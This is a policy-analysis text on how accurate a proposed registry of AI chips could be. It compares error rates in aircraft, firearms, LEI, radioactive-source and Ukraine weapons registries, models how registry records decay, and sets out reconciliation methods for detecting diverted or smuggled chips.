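Until 2010 the US aircraft register relied on owners to report changes, as many proposed chip registries would. Registrations never expired. Owners had to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when they sold or scrapped an aircraft or moved, and many didn't. In *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the FAA estimated that 36.5 per cent of its 357,000 records were inaccurate or questionable. These included records of scrapped aircraft, aircraft whose new owners had never registered them, and aircraft whose owners the agency could no longer contact.

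The FAA had already tried sending out forms. It required a yearly report from 1970 to 1978, and from 1980 it required one whenever three years passed without certain kinds of registration activity. Owners who didn't reply could lose their registration. But the post office returned many of the forms, and many of the orders revoking registrations, as undeliverable. The FAA eventually told owners they didn't need to return the form if nothing had changed. After that, it couldn't tell from a missing reply whether the owner had nothing to report or had sold the aircraft years earlier.

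Deleting the doubtful entries was also risky, because a new owner who had not registered the aircraft might still be flying it. If the FAA then reissued the aircraft's number, two aircraft could be flying under the same number. About 17,000 aircraft had been listed as "Sale Reported" for more than six months.

Some commenters on the FAA's plans wanted it to fine owners who ignored the forms. The agency replied that it already had that power. A fine is of little use against an owner whose address is wrong. Starting in October 2010, the FAA instead ended all existing registrations over three years and made new ones expire after three years. If an owner didn't renew, the agency would cancel the aircraft's N-number and keep it out of use for five years, in case the aircraft was still flying.

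The FAA compared three renewal periods with the existing system.

| System | Expected share of wrong records | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing three-yearly reports | 36.5% | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every seven years | 21.7% | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every five years | 12.5% | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every three years | 5.7% | $29.9 million |

Three-year renewal costs between $4 and $5 a year per aircraft, which is very little compared with the price of an aircraft. The 5.7 per cent figure is a forecast made before the first registration expired, so it isn't evidence that the remedy worked. Cancelling an entry removes an error from the register but doesn't locate the aircraft, and an owner who ignores the letters may keep flying it unregistered.

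Airlines, lessors and banks worried that a missed form could ground an aircraft or invalidate its insurance. The FAA responded by adding a second reminder and sending the first one 180 days before expiry.

Renewal works less well when holders face few consequences for skipping it. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies a company or other organisation in financial transactions, and its holder is supposed to confirm the details every year. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, reported more than 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026 and a renewal rate of 57.1 per cent (*The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026*), down from 61.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2022 (*Higher data quality due to increasing renewal rate in the third quarter*).

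A lapsed record isn't current, in the sense used earlier, but it may still be correct. Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, complained in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that people misunderstood this, since a code stays valid after its renewal date. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) gave the system an average data quality score of 99.99 for August. That score probably isn't the share of records that are true, because so many holders have stopped confirming theirs.

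GLEIF also lets anyone who uses the data challenge a record. About 80 per cent of the challenges in August led to a change. People mostly challenge records they doubt, so this is weak evidence about the other records, but it shows that users find mistakes that routine checks have missed. GLEIF's June *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) put the duplicate rate below 0.2 per cent, so duplicates seem to be a much smaller problem than records nobody has renewed.

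Lapse rates differ greatly between countries. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells LEI services, calculated from GLEIF's statistics for April 2026 that 38 per cent of operating entities' LEIs had lapsed worldwide. The rate was 60 per cent in the United States and 55 per cent in the United Kingdom, but only 15 per cent in India, where the central bank ties the codes to companies' banking obligations. A company that needs a current code to deal with its bank has a much stronger reason to renew, though other differences between Indian and American companies may explain part of the gap.

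### Mistakes by the registry's staff

Strict reporting rules don't guarantee accurate entries either. In the United States, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) must approve any transfer of a machine gun, a silencer or certain other weapons in advance, so it should know about every lawful transfer. Possessing an unregistered one of these weapons is punishable by up to ten years in prison. ATF records them in the National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record, which covered 1,906,786 weapons in November 2006.

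The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) reviewed this registry in *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007). It surveyed ATF inspectors, who compare the registry with the weapons on dealers' premises. Of the 299 who had inspected dealers in these weapons, 46.5 per cent said they found a discrepancy always or most of the time. Asked about the cause, 44.4 per cent said it was a registry error always or most of the time, and only 2 per cent said it was a dealer error that often.

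These figures describe inspections, not individual records, so an inspection of 300 weapons that turns up one wrong serial number counts the same as one that turns up 100. The answers also depend on inspectors' memories. But the inspectors worked for ATF and had no obvious reason to blame its registry rather than the dealers.

The registry's staff had no common manual. One might enter a nine-millimetre calibre as ".9", another as ".9mm" and a third as ".9m", so a search for one version could miss the others. The software sometimes created a second record when someone changed a weapon's details. If several weapons were on one form, changing one weapon's record altered all the others. The same fault would be serious in a chip registry that lets a company report a 72-chip rack on one form, because replacing one module could change 71 correct entries.

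Staff were also slow to correct known errors. In March 2007 they had a backlog of 61 discrepancy reports from inspectors, and one employee was working on it part-time. Some errors were still there at the dealer's next inspection, which could be three years later.

ATF hired more staff, trained them and began holding monthly meetings. The average time to process an application fell from 30 days in 2004 to eight days in 2006. DOJ OIG did not measure whether the records became more accurate, though a few inspectors thought they did. Online filing would have reduced typing errors, but ATF suspended work on the online system for lack of money. It estimated that finishing the system and running it for two years would cost about $14 million.

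Opinions of the registry depended on how people used it. ATF special agents, who investigate crimes, told DOJ OIG that the information they received was accurate. They usually asked about one weapon or person and supplied many details, whereas inspectors compared a dealer's entire stock with the registry. A chip registry could likewise satisfy officials who look up single serial numbers and still contain many errors.

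There appears to be no published error rate for registries of radioactive sources. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) National Source Tracking System covers high-risk sealed sources used in medicine, industry and research. Companies must report when they make, transfer, receive, take apart or dispose of one. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Asks*, the NRC expects 977 organisations to file 17,825 reports a year, taking a total of 2,181 hours, or about seven minutes a report. Each holder must also reconcile its inventory with the system by 31 January every year, according to the NRC.

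A yearly comparison should catch most honest mistakes, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of its effect. Auditors have found problems in the data and procedures around the tracking system. Nextgov's *IG: Improve system for tracking radioactive material* (2006) reports that the NRC's inspector general warned that the analysis behind the system relied on unreliable data from an interim database. The *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Web-Based Licensing System* (2025) found that the licensing and inspection modules of a database that supplies licence information to the tracking system "do not contain quality data".

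An unannounced random audit by the inspector general found errors in 38 to 44 per cent of the NRC's records for its own equipment at its headquarters, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC rapped over gun accounting*. These items cost up to $50,000 each, a range that includes most AI chips. The NRC owned, held and used them itself, so it had far fewer changes to record than a chip registry would. The audit shows that an organisation can lose track of goods in its own building, but it did not measure the accuracy of the source tracking system.

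### Serial numbers in a war

The clearest evidence that a remedy worked comes from US weapons sent to Ukraine. The Defense Department records some types by serial number, including Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. Someone must check each item within 90 days of its entry in the database and then once a year. The database marks an item as "delinquent" if nobody has checked it in time, so a delinquent item may still be where it should be. In an evaluation published in January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons, according to Task & Purpose.

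The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) reported in its *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) that the delinquent share fell from 60 per cent in June 2023 to 12 per cent in May 2024. The two percentages seem to measure different things. The first matches the share by value, since DoD OIG's January 2024 report gives $1.005 billion of $1.699 billion in weapons as delinquent, or 59 per cent. The second can't be a share of value, because the $200 million still delinquent in May 2024 was about 8 per cent of $2.61 billion. By value, the delinquent share fell from 59 to about 8 per cent, a larger drop than the published one.

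Several changes contributed to this. The Ukrainian armed forces began sending quarterly inventories, and US staff compared them with the database. The rules allowed bar-code scanners. US military departments sent more of the serial numbers before shipment, and soldiers at the transfer site in Poland received training on which items to record. DoD OIG sampled 141 items that came directly from the United States between April 2023 and February 2024, and staff had entered 97 per cent of them in the database within 45 days.

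Part of the improvement came from reclassifying old entries. When Ukraine reported a weapon lost, destroyed or fired, US staff marked the entry inactive and stopped counting it as delinquent. This is the right way to deal with a ghost entry if the report is true. But Ukrainian forces later found 421 items in their stocks that they had listed as lost, destroyed or used up.

The database was much worse for weapons that reached Ukraine from other countries. In a sample of 175 such items, 30 per cent had no inventory data, and staff had entered 29 per cent only after Ukraine had counted them or the paperwork had arrived. The State Department approved these transfers but had stopped sending the approvals to the agency that ran the database, because the approvals had introduced errors. Of 13 US military offices in the supplying countries, only two said their hosts consistently told them about actual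 shipments. In one case, the database listed missiles that an official in the supplying country believed had never left.

Chip resales could cause the same problem, since Nvidia and BIS may not find out when a company sells used servers to a company in another country.

The table compares the five registries.

| Registry | What counted as an error | Rate | Main cause | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
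| US civil aircraft | Doubtful status or an owner the FAA couldn't contact | 36.5% of records | Owners didn't report changes | Registration expires after three years | 5.7% forecast |
| US restricted firearms | A mismatch found during an inspection | 46.5% of inspectors found one always or mostly | Data entry, software and slow corrections | Staff, training and meetings | Faster processing; accuracy not measured |
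| LEI | No renewal on time | 38% lapsed | Few consequences for most holders | Link to banking in India | 15% lapsed in India |
| US radioactive sources | No published measure | Unknown | Unreliable data in related databases | Yearly reconciliation | Unknown |
| US weapons in Ukraine | No inventory on time | 59% by value | War, late serial numbers and missing reports | Quarterly inventories and early serial numbers | 8% by value after a year |

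### How chips compare

Aircraft are probably the closest match to AI chips in how people own and finance them. A bank may lend against an aircraft that a leasing company owns and an airline flies, just as Alder Finance I owns a rack that Johor Hosting holds. But an aircraft has its number painted on the outside and can't lawfully fly without a valid registration, while a chip can run in a locked building regardless of its registry entry. Chips also change hands or leave service sooner, often after three to eight years, so their entries need more frequent updates.

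Like firearms, chips are small and easy to hide. Registries of radioactive sources show that a limited number of professional holders can be asked to check their stock every year. Large cloud companies could do the same, since they already keep inventories for their own purposes. Small buyers and second-hand dealers are less likely to have staff for these checks. A company may also hold thousands of chips, so one missed report can make far more entries wrong than one unreported aircraft sale.

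Exported weapons move between countries much as exported chips do, but soldiers fire missiles and lose equipment in battle, so a weapons registry entry can become wrong within hours of the last inventory. Data centre staff can usually count their chips safely. Many chips can also be checked remotely while running, whereas someone has to go to a stored missile to read its serial number.

We therefore can't assume that a chip registry would have the same error rate as the older registries. But they suggest that a chip registry relying only on voluntary updates could have errors in a third of its entries, and that regular checks can help a great deal when someone acts on the results. The US Energy Department failed to do so when it wrote off differences in its nuclear material records instead of investigating them, according to Government Executive's *IG: Energy cannot account for nuclear materials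 at 15 locations* (2009).

### A simple model of decay

In a simple model, a registry's decay rate, the rate at which correct entries become wrong, is c × u a year. Here c is the share of entries that should change each year, for example because someone sells, moves or scraps the chip, and u is the share of those changes that nobody reports.

Suppose c is 0.25 and u is 0.2. Out of 100 correct entries, 25 change in a year and five of those changes go unreported, so the decay rate is 5 per cent. In the second year there are only about 95 correct entries left to go wrong, so slightly fewer do. If this happens continuously, starting from a perfect registry, the wrong share after t years is

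wrong share = 1 − e^(−cut)

After five years, c × u × t is 0.25 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.25, and the wrong share is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent. In a registry of a million chips, that would be about 221,000 wrong entries. The wrong share would take about ten weeks to reach 1 per cent, the share of missing chips that the CNAS inspection plan was meant to detect.

These values of c and u are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured either for AI chips. The value of c is at least plausible, because the service lives given earlier imply that retirement alone would change between an eighth and a third of the entries each year in a fleet of constant size. Failures, sales and moves would add to that. There is much less evidence for u. DoD OIG's samples suggest that u could differ greatly between direct shipments and transfers through other countries, although missing inventory data isn't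 quite the same as an unreported change.

The result depends heavily on both numbers. The table shows the wrong share after five years.

| Share of entries that change each year (c) | 5% unreported | 20% unreported | 40% unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 25% | 6% | 22% | 39% |
| 50% | 12% | 39% | 63% |

Halving c has the same effect as halving u, because only their product matters. A regulator has little control over c, since companies decide how often to sell or replace chips, so it has to reduce u. The model also applies to individual fields. The user field may change several times a year on a rented chip, so with the same reporting habits it would become inaccurate much faster than the owner field.

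### The effect of regular checks

Now suppose that someone checks every entry every k years and corrects all the errors. The wrong share falls to zero at each check and then climbs again. Its average over the whole period is

average wrong share = 1 − (1 − e^(−cuk)) / (cuk)

With the same 5 per cent decay rate, the results are as follows.

| Time between checks | Average wrong share | Wrong share just before a check |
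|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| One year | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Three years | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Five years | 11.5% | 22.1% |

The average share of wrong entries is roughly half the annual decay rate multiplied by the number of years between checks. If the registry checks all its entries on one day every three years, its accuracy depends on how long ago the last check was. If it checks a third of them each year, the share of wrong entries stays close to 7 per cent.

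The FAA's forecasts rise faster with longer renewal periods than this model predicts. A decay rate of about 4 per cent matches the agency's forecast of 5.7 per cent for three-year renewal, but gives only about 13 per cent for seven-year renewal, where the FAA expected 21.7. The agency may have assumed that owners become harder to find the longer it goes without contact. If that is also true of chip holders, long gaps between checks would reduce accuracy more than the table suggests.

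A yearly check also depends on holders responding. Suppose 57 per cent respond each year, roughly the LEI renewal rate, and the registry corrects only their entries. If a different random group responds each time, about 8 per cent of entries are wrong just before the fifth check, compared with 4.9 per cent if everyone responds. If the same 43 per cent never respond, about 12 per cent are wrong. The second case is probably more realistic, because a company that forgets to report a sale may well forget the yearly form too. Registry staff should therefore concentrate on holders who have missed several checks, rather than look only at this year's response rate.

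### Growth hides decay

A fast-growing registry can look accurate because most of its entries are new. Suppose the number of entries grows at a continuous rate g and every new entry is correct. New entries then dilute the old errors while the old entries go on decaying. The wrong share rises until these two effects balance:

decay of correct entries = dilution by new entries

cu(1 − w) = gw

Here w is the wrong share. Solving for it gives

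w = cu / (cu + g)

With a decay rate of 5 per cent, the wrong share settles at these levels.

| Continuous growth rate (g) | Growth in one year | Wrong share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 65% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 22% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 50% |

The rate g is the growth in the total number of entries, net of entries closed for retired chips. Over decades, a registry with no growth and no checks would end up with almost no correct entries.

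Suppose a registry has grown at the fastest of these rates for years, so that 9 per cent of its entries are wrong. If sales then slow and it grows by only 5 per cent a year, the wrong share rises to 13 per cent after one year, 20 per cent after three and 25 per cent after five, even though companies report as accurately as before. The share rises only because fewer new entries are diluting the old errors, but an official might conclude that companies had become careless or that smuggling had increased.

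Growth lowers the share of entries that are wrong but increases their number. A registry that starts with a million correct entries and stays the same size has 221,000 wrong ones after five years. If it grows at the fastest rate instead, only 8.5 per cent of its entries are wrong by then, but it has 12.2 million entries, so just over a million are wrong. An agency looking for missing chips would have almost five times as many errors to investigate.

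Part of the fall in the delinquent share for Ukraine came from dilution, because the value of the listed weapons rose from $1.699 billion to $2.61 billion between June 2023 and May 2024. If staff had cleared none of the delinquent items and checked all the new ones on time, the share would still have fallen from 59 to 39 per cent. It fell to 8 per cent, so most of the improvement was real. Older deliveries remained the main problem, since two-thirds of the items still delinquent in April 2024 had arrived in 2022.

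To avoid being misled by growth, auditors can publish a separate error rate for each year's entries. If 5 per cent of one-year-old entries and 22 per cent of five-year-old entries are wrong, the registry is decaying at the rate in the example, whatever its overall error rate. Researchers could also use these figures to replace the illustrative decay rate with a measured one.

### Where the model breaks down

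The model assumes that a wrong entry stays wrong until someone checks it, but later reports can correct earlier omissions. In the example of the five changes to one rack, a single accurate report in 2030 would correct every current field. If each reported change corrected the whole entry in this way, the wrong share after t years would be

wrong share = u × (1 − e^(−ct))

With the same values of c and u, this gives a share of wrong records of 14 per cent after five years instead of 22, and the share could never exceed 20 per cent. Such corrections may help explain why about two-thirds of the aircraft records were still good after decades of poor reporting. They can't fix the record of a chip that someone has scrapped or smuggled, because nobody will file another report about it. A real registry would have both kinds of error, so its share of wrong records would probably lie between the two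 results.

Diversion violates several of the model's assumptions. The model treats errors as independent, but a smuggler may take 2,000 chips from one company on one day. The model could then be right about the average number of errors but far off in any given year. It also assumes that every holder is equally likely to leave a change unreported. Careless companies fail to report some of their changes, whereas a smuggler conceals all of his and may also file false reports.

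Checks may not correct the smuggler's entries either. The model assumes that a yearly check finds every error, but if holders only have to confirm their entries, the smuggler will confirm his false ones on time and the check will miss them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants prepared replicas even for physical inspections.

Growth in sales may not dilute these errors, because smugglers can divert chips soon after buying them. Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers divert 5 per cent of all new chips immediately and always falsely confirm their entries. Then 5 per cent of the registry's entries will be false however fast sales grow. If honest holders confirm and correct their entries every year, an average of about 2.5 per cent of those entries will be wrong at any time, and the registry's overall error rate will be about 7 per cent. Asking for confirmations every three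 months would lower the overall rate to just under 6 per cent, but all the smugglers' false entries would remain.

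## Reconciling the registry with other records

A holder who has lost or smuggled chips can still confirm their registry entries on time every year. In reconciliation, registry staff compare the entries with records that someone else keeps, such as a manufacturer's shipping list or a bank's list of collateral, and try to explain every difference. Comparing totals is faster, but comparing the identifiers of individual chips finds errors that cancel out in a total.

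### Comparing totals

The method for totals comes from nuclear material accounting. A plant that handles plutonium regularly adds its receipts to its opening stock, subtracts its shipments, and compares the result with what it measures on site. Nuclear accountants call the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Even an honest plutonium plant rarely has zero material unaccounted for (MUF). Some plutonium sticks to the pipes, and every weighing and chemical analysis has an error. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. MUF could then be 80 kilograms with nothing missing, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Nuclear inspectors therefore have to judge whether MUF is larger than measurement error can explain.

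Measurement error matters much less for chips because they come in whole units. Someone may miscount a room of 1,000 chips, but a recount can give the exact number. If the totals still differ, either a record is wrong or late, or chips are missing. The equivalent of MUF is the unaccounted balance, which is the number of chips that should exist according to production and disposal records but that no holder declares. This invented example shows one country's balance for a year.

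| Line | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Deliveries | + 400,000 |
| Exports | − 0 |
| Proven destruction | − 50,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 1,350,000 |
| Stock that holders declare | − 1,322,000 |
| Difference | 28,000 |
| Traced to repair | − 15,000 |
| Traced to late filings | − 6,000 |
| Unaccounted balance | 7,000 |

Operators had removed the 15,000 chips in repair from their declarations before the repair depots declared them. The 6,000 late filings came from buyers who received chips in December and reported them in January. Staff should accept these explanations only with a list of serial numbers, since a depot could claim to have 15,000 chips to cover for a smuggler.

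The remaining 7,000 chips are about half a per cent of the expected stock. Carelessness could account for all of them, so they don't prove smuggling. At the failure and reporting rates assumed earlier for one fleet, operators with a million chips would fail to report 10,000 removals in a year.

The registry should carry the 7,000 forward into the next year's opening stock. If it starts again from the chips it has found, a smuggler who takes 7,000 a year will cause only a small discrepancy each year, and after five years nobody will see that 35,000 chips are gone. Staff should also calculate a separate balance for each chip model and each large holder. Otherwise, a surplus of old A100s could hide a shortage of new B300s.

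Two accurate records can differ widely if one counts chips when they are bought and the other when they start running. In the *Methodology* for its data on who owns AI chips, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025 but had about 497,000 running, because some were waiting for a power supply. Registry staff who compared purchases with chips in service would wrongly report about 23,000 GPUs as missing.

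A company's power capacity provides a rough check on the number of chips it declares. CoreWeave disclosed 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later, an increase of about 1,472 watts per new GPU. Epoch AI estimated 1,454 watts per GPU from server specifications. At that rate, the added capacity would supply about 199,000 new GPUs, close to the disclosed increase of 197,000. The comparison assumes that almost all the new GPUs were H100s or H200s. This kind of check could expose a company that lacked the power to run most of its declared chips, but it is too imprecise to resolve a discrepancy of 2,000 chips.

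*Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies the same idea to the computing that chips do. Inspectors would add up the computing that a data centre declares and compare it with a total estimated from power meters and other sensors. Because the second total is an estimate, measurement error would matter here, as it does for plutonium.

A balance can also be negative. If holders declare 1,352,000 chips when the records predict 1,350,000, either some chips arrived by an unrecorded route or two companies declared the same chips. To prevent double declarations, only a chip's holder should declare it.

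A balance of zero doesn't prove that every chip is where it was declared to be. If a registry had asked Company-1 to declare the servers it allegedly sent to China, the company could have falsely declared them all, and the totals would still have matched. Staff need evidence from outside the company to detect such a false declaration.

### Matching identifiers

The 7,000 in the example is a net figure. Suppose staff compare serial numbers and find 33,000 expected chips that nobody has declared, and 5,000 declared chips that have no entry, perhaps because someone imported them privately. The difference is still 28,000. But after staff trace 21,000 of the undeclared chips to repair and late filings, 12,000 are still missing. The net figure is 5,000 lower because it subtracts the unexpected chips.

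To match identifiers, staff could follow these steps:

1. Choose a moment, such as midnight on 31 December, and take both lists as they stood then.
2. Check that both lists cover the same chip models and count the same unit. A list of 100 servers and a list of 800 modules may describe the same equipment.
3. Put all the serial numbers in one format, for example by removing spaces and hyphens, and keep the originals.
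4. Match the serial numbers exactly, try the UUID for any chips left over, and have a person decide on near matches.
5. Compare the model, owner, holder and location of each matched chip.
6. Sort the remaining differences by type and investigate them.

Suppose the registry has six entries for a small server room, and a technician scans six chips there, but most of the scanned identifiers don't match the ones in the registry.

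| Serial number | In the registry | In the scan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1652-0981 | H100 | H100 | Match |
| 1652-1002 | H100 | H200 | Conflict |
| 1652-1003 | H100 | Not found | Missing from the scan |
| 1652-1004 | H100, typed as 1652-1O04 | H100 | Match after correction |
| 1652-1005 | H100, entered twice | H100 | Duplicate |
| 1652-1006 | No entry | H100 | Missing from the registry |
| 1652-1007 | No entry | H100 | Missing from the registry |

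One ghost entry and one duplicate offset two unregistered chips in the total. The same would happen on a larger scale in the national registry described at the start, whose total was exactly right. Matching its entries against a perfect list of chips would expose all 100,000 errors.

The order of investigation affects how much work there is, because solving the easy cases first removes many of the hard ones.

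| Order | Outcome | Common causes | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duplicate | The owner and holder both registered the chip, or someone copied a label | Merge the entries if there is one chip; check the device keys if there are two |
| 2 | Conflict | An unreported sale or move, or a typing mistake | Get the contract or delivery note and correct the wrong record |
| 3 | Missing from the registry | Old stock, a private import or an unreported replacement | Find the chip in the manufacturer's records and open an entry |
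| 4 | Missing from the other record | Repair, scrapping, theft or diversion | Question the last confirmed holder |

Staff should correct typing mistakes first. If 0.5% of 1,350,000 entries had a mistyped serial number, 6,750 chips would appear to be missing from the registry and another 6,750 from the other record. These 13,500 false leads would be almost twice the unaccounted balance in the example.

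Staff should also finish matching every site before they question holders about missing chips. A chip missing from Johor may turn up in Penang, as chip 1652-0417 did when it went for repair. They should then start with holders who are missing many recent chips, because diversion tends to be concentrated in a few companies.

How much staff can learn by comparing the registry with another record depends on who compiled that record. If the same employee wrote a company's declaration and its inventory, the two are likely to agree even when both are wrong. The manufacturer's shipping list is better evidence of what the company received, but it can't show whether the company still has the chips. To check that, staff need a later record from someone outside the company, such as a repair depot, an insurer or an inspector.

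### The estimate of 20.2 million chips

The best-known public attempt to account for the world's AI chips uses totals. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* reported that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

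The total number of AI chips depends on which chips are counted. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) covers the flagship AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but excludes gaming cards and other companies' chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures, the Nvidia estimate starts in 2022, on the assumption that a chip lasts three to six years. Nvidia refers to "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries", but that number can't be used in the same reconciliation unless Nvidia explains which GPUs it includes.

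"Traced" has a looser meaning here than in a registry, because Epoch AI didn't follow individual chips. For Nvidia's largest customers, it started with Nvidia's statements that a few very large buyers, known as hyperscalers, account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then used analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and checked some of the results against those companies' capital spending.

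To turn shares of revenue into numbers of chips, Epoch AI also had to allow for discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than other buyers, they get more chips than their share of revenue suggests, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at 0.5 and d between 5 and 10 per cent, the factor is between about 1.03 and 1.06.

Small changes in these assumptions can change an estimate by tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025 from about 11 to about 13 per cent, because Meta's capital spending had grown so much. It puts Nvidia's 2024 sales of Hopper chips at about 2.7 million, and two percentage points of that would be 54,000 chips. An error of that size is reasonable in a study of market shares, but it is nearly eight times the unaccounted balance in the national example.

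The total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a correction to its code that raised its estimate of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its assumed prices slightly, which returned the total almost to its earlier level. Unsold chips are hard to count too, because Nvidia and AMD report their inventories in dollars, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and the ownership figures exclude all of it.

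An owner listed correctly in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* might still be the wrong owner for a registry, because the dataset attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". It may list a technology company when a special-purpose company has legal title. It also counts most chips when the vendor delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker, so some chips attributed to Microsoft could still be in a Taiwanese factory. The dataset doesn't include locations. In separate work, Epoch AI has identified data centres containing about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or roughly 3 million.

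Most of the 4.5 million chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip owners says the "other" group includes dozens of neoclouds, government-backed projects, research laboratories and companies that buy chips for themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* says researchers could probably trace all but about a million of the chips. It doesn't show how it calculated that number, which it uses as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

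This limit is probably too high in one way, because the million chips are unlikely to be in one place. But it could also be too low, because Epoch AI assumes that no chips attributed to the largest buyers later went to China, and its Nvidia count omits chips sold before 2022.

Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers took computing power equal to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China in 2024 and 2025. This range can't be compared directly with the million untraced chips because one Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the top of the range would be about 640,000 Blackwells.

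A registry could replace many of these assumptions with reports from sellers and holders. Until holders declare their stock, the sales estimates can't be compared with it, so the 4.5 million is only the number of chips whose owners Epoch AI couldn't name, not a gap between sales and declared stock.

### Chips that never had an entry

A balance starts from a known production total, so a chip made outside the recorded supply chain doesn't appear as missing, even if the factory has published a commitment to its production record.

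Component records can help staff check the registry. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, and most also go through TSMC's advanced packaging. If the memory makers deliver 8.8 million stacks for a chip that uses eight, packagers can make at most 1.1 million chips. If the registry lists only a million, staff should ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks.

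Some of those stacks will be in storage, and some will have gone into packages that failed testing. Investigators would need the packagers' failure rates to work out how many were in failed packages. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components similarly compares estimated production with the supply of wafers, packaging and memory, but it also relies on estimated yields. A secret batch of a few thousand chips would be too small to detect given that uncertainty.

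*How to Catch a GPU* argues that a secret factory couldn't make leading AI chips today because the plant would be too large and complex. This seems right for a small group of smugglers, but a government can run its own fabs openly and not share their records. A registry would therefore need China's cooperation to count Huawei's chips reliably.

Chips that predate the registry are probably a more immediate problem. If a registry takes holders' first declarations as its opening stock, any chip they leave out will never appear in the balance. The registry could reduce these omissions by giving holders a few months to register chips without a penalty. Old sales records would also help, although many of the buyers they list will have since sold their chips.

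Staff could estimate how many old chips remain unregistered from an independent sample. Suppose the registry lists 170,000 A100s, and repair shops report the serial numbers of 2,000 A100s that customers bring in during a year. If 1,700 of those have entries, about 85 per cent of all A100s are registered, and the total is about

170,000 / 0.85 = 200,000

About 30,000 A100s have no registry entry, assuming that unregistered chips are as likely as registered ones to be sent to shops that report serial numbers. Smugglers would avoid those shops, so the real number is probably higher.

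Investigators can also look for buildings that contain undeclared chips, though this works only for large clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a classifier for satellite images that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all four below that size. A large site usually needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

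Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A site with 100 H100s uses about 100 kilowatts, as do many ordinary businesses. Staff would therefore have to find small groups of old chips mainly through paperwork, or when someone tries to sell, repair or borrow against them.

### A serial number in a Shanghai loan filing

In November 2026 Bloomberg identified a restricted rack in China from a bank's filing that gave the rack's serial number. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the GB300 NVL72 rack, held at a Shanghai data centre, to obtain a loan of 96 million yuan. It is illegal to ship such racks to China without a US licence.

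Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database. The result showed that Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology had made the product, and the model name matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72 rack. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought it or when, citing company policy. It is still unclear how the rack reached China.

With a registry, an official could have taken the search further, using the rack's serial number to look up its 72 GPUs, their last reported holder and the date of the last confirmed transfer. If the holder was a server distributor in Singapore, for example, the official could then have asked the distributor for delivery papers.

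The filing alone would not justify changing the rack's location in the registry. A dishonest borrower could have copied the serial number of a rack in another country to get a loan. The database confirmed that the number belonged to the right kind of product, which makes the filing more credible, but it didn't show where the rack was. The registry should mark the entry "disputed" and ask the last holder to produce the rack. The filing also doesn't show who diverted the rack. Shanghai Shuoyao has said it provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent Nvidia hardware to the site.

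Other documents in the same investigation were less specific. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but not their serial numbers. If each server had eight GPUs, a registry's operator could add 256 chips to an estimate of diversion but couldn't match them to any entries. A customs record from May 2025 shows an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to the same company. The shipment was described as "storage chassis", but its product code was for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which is too much for a storage chassis and within the price range for a Hopper server.

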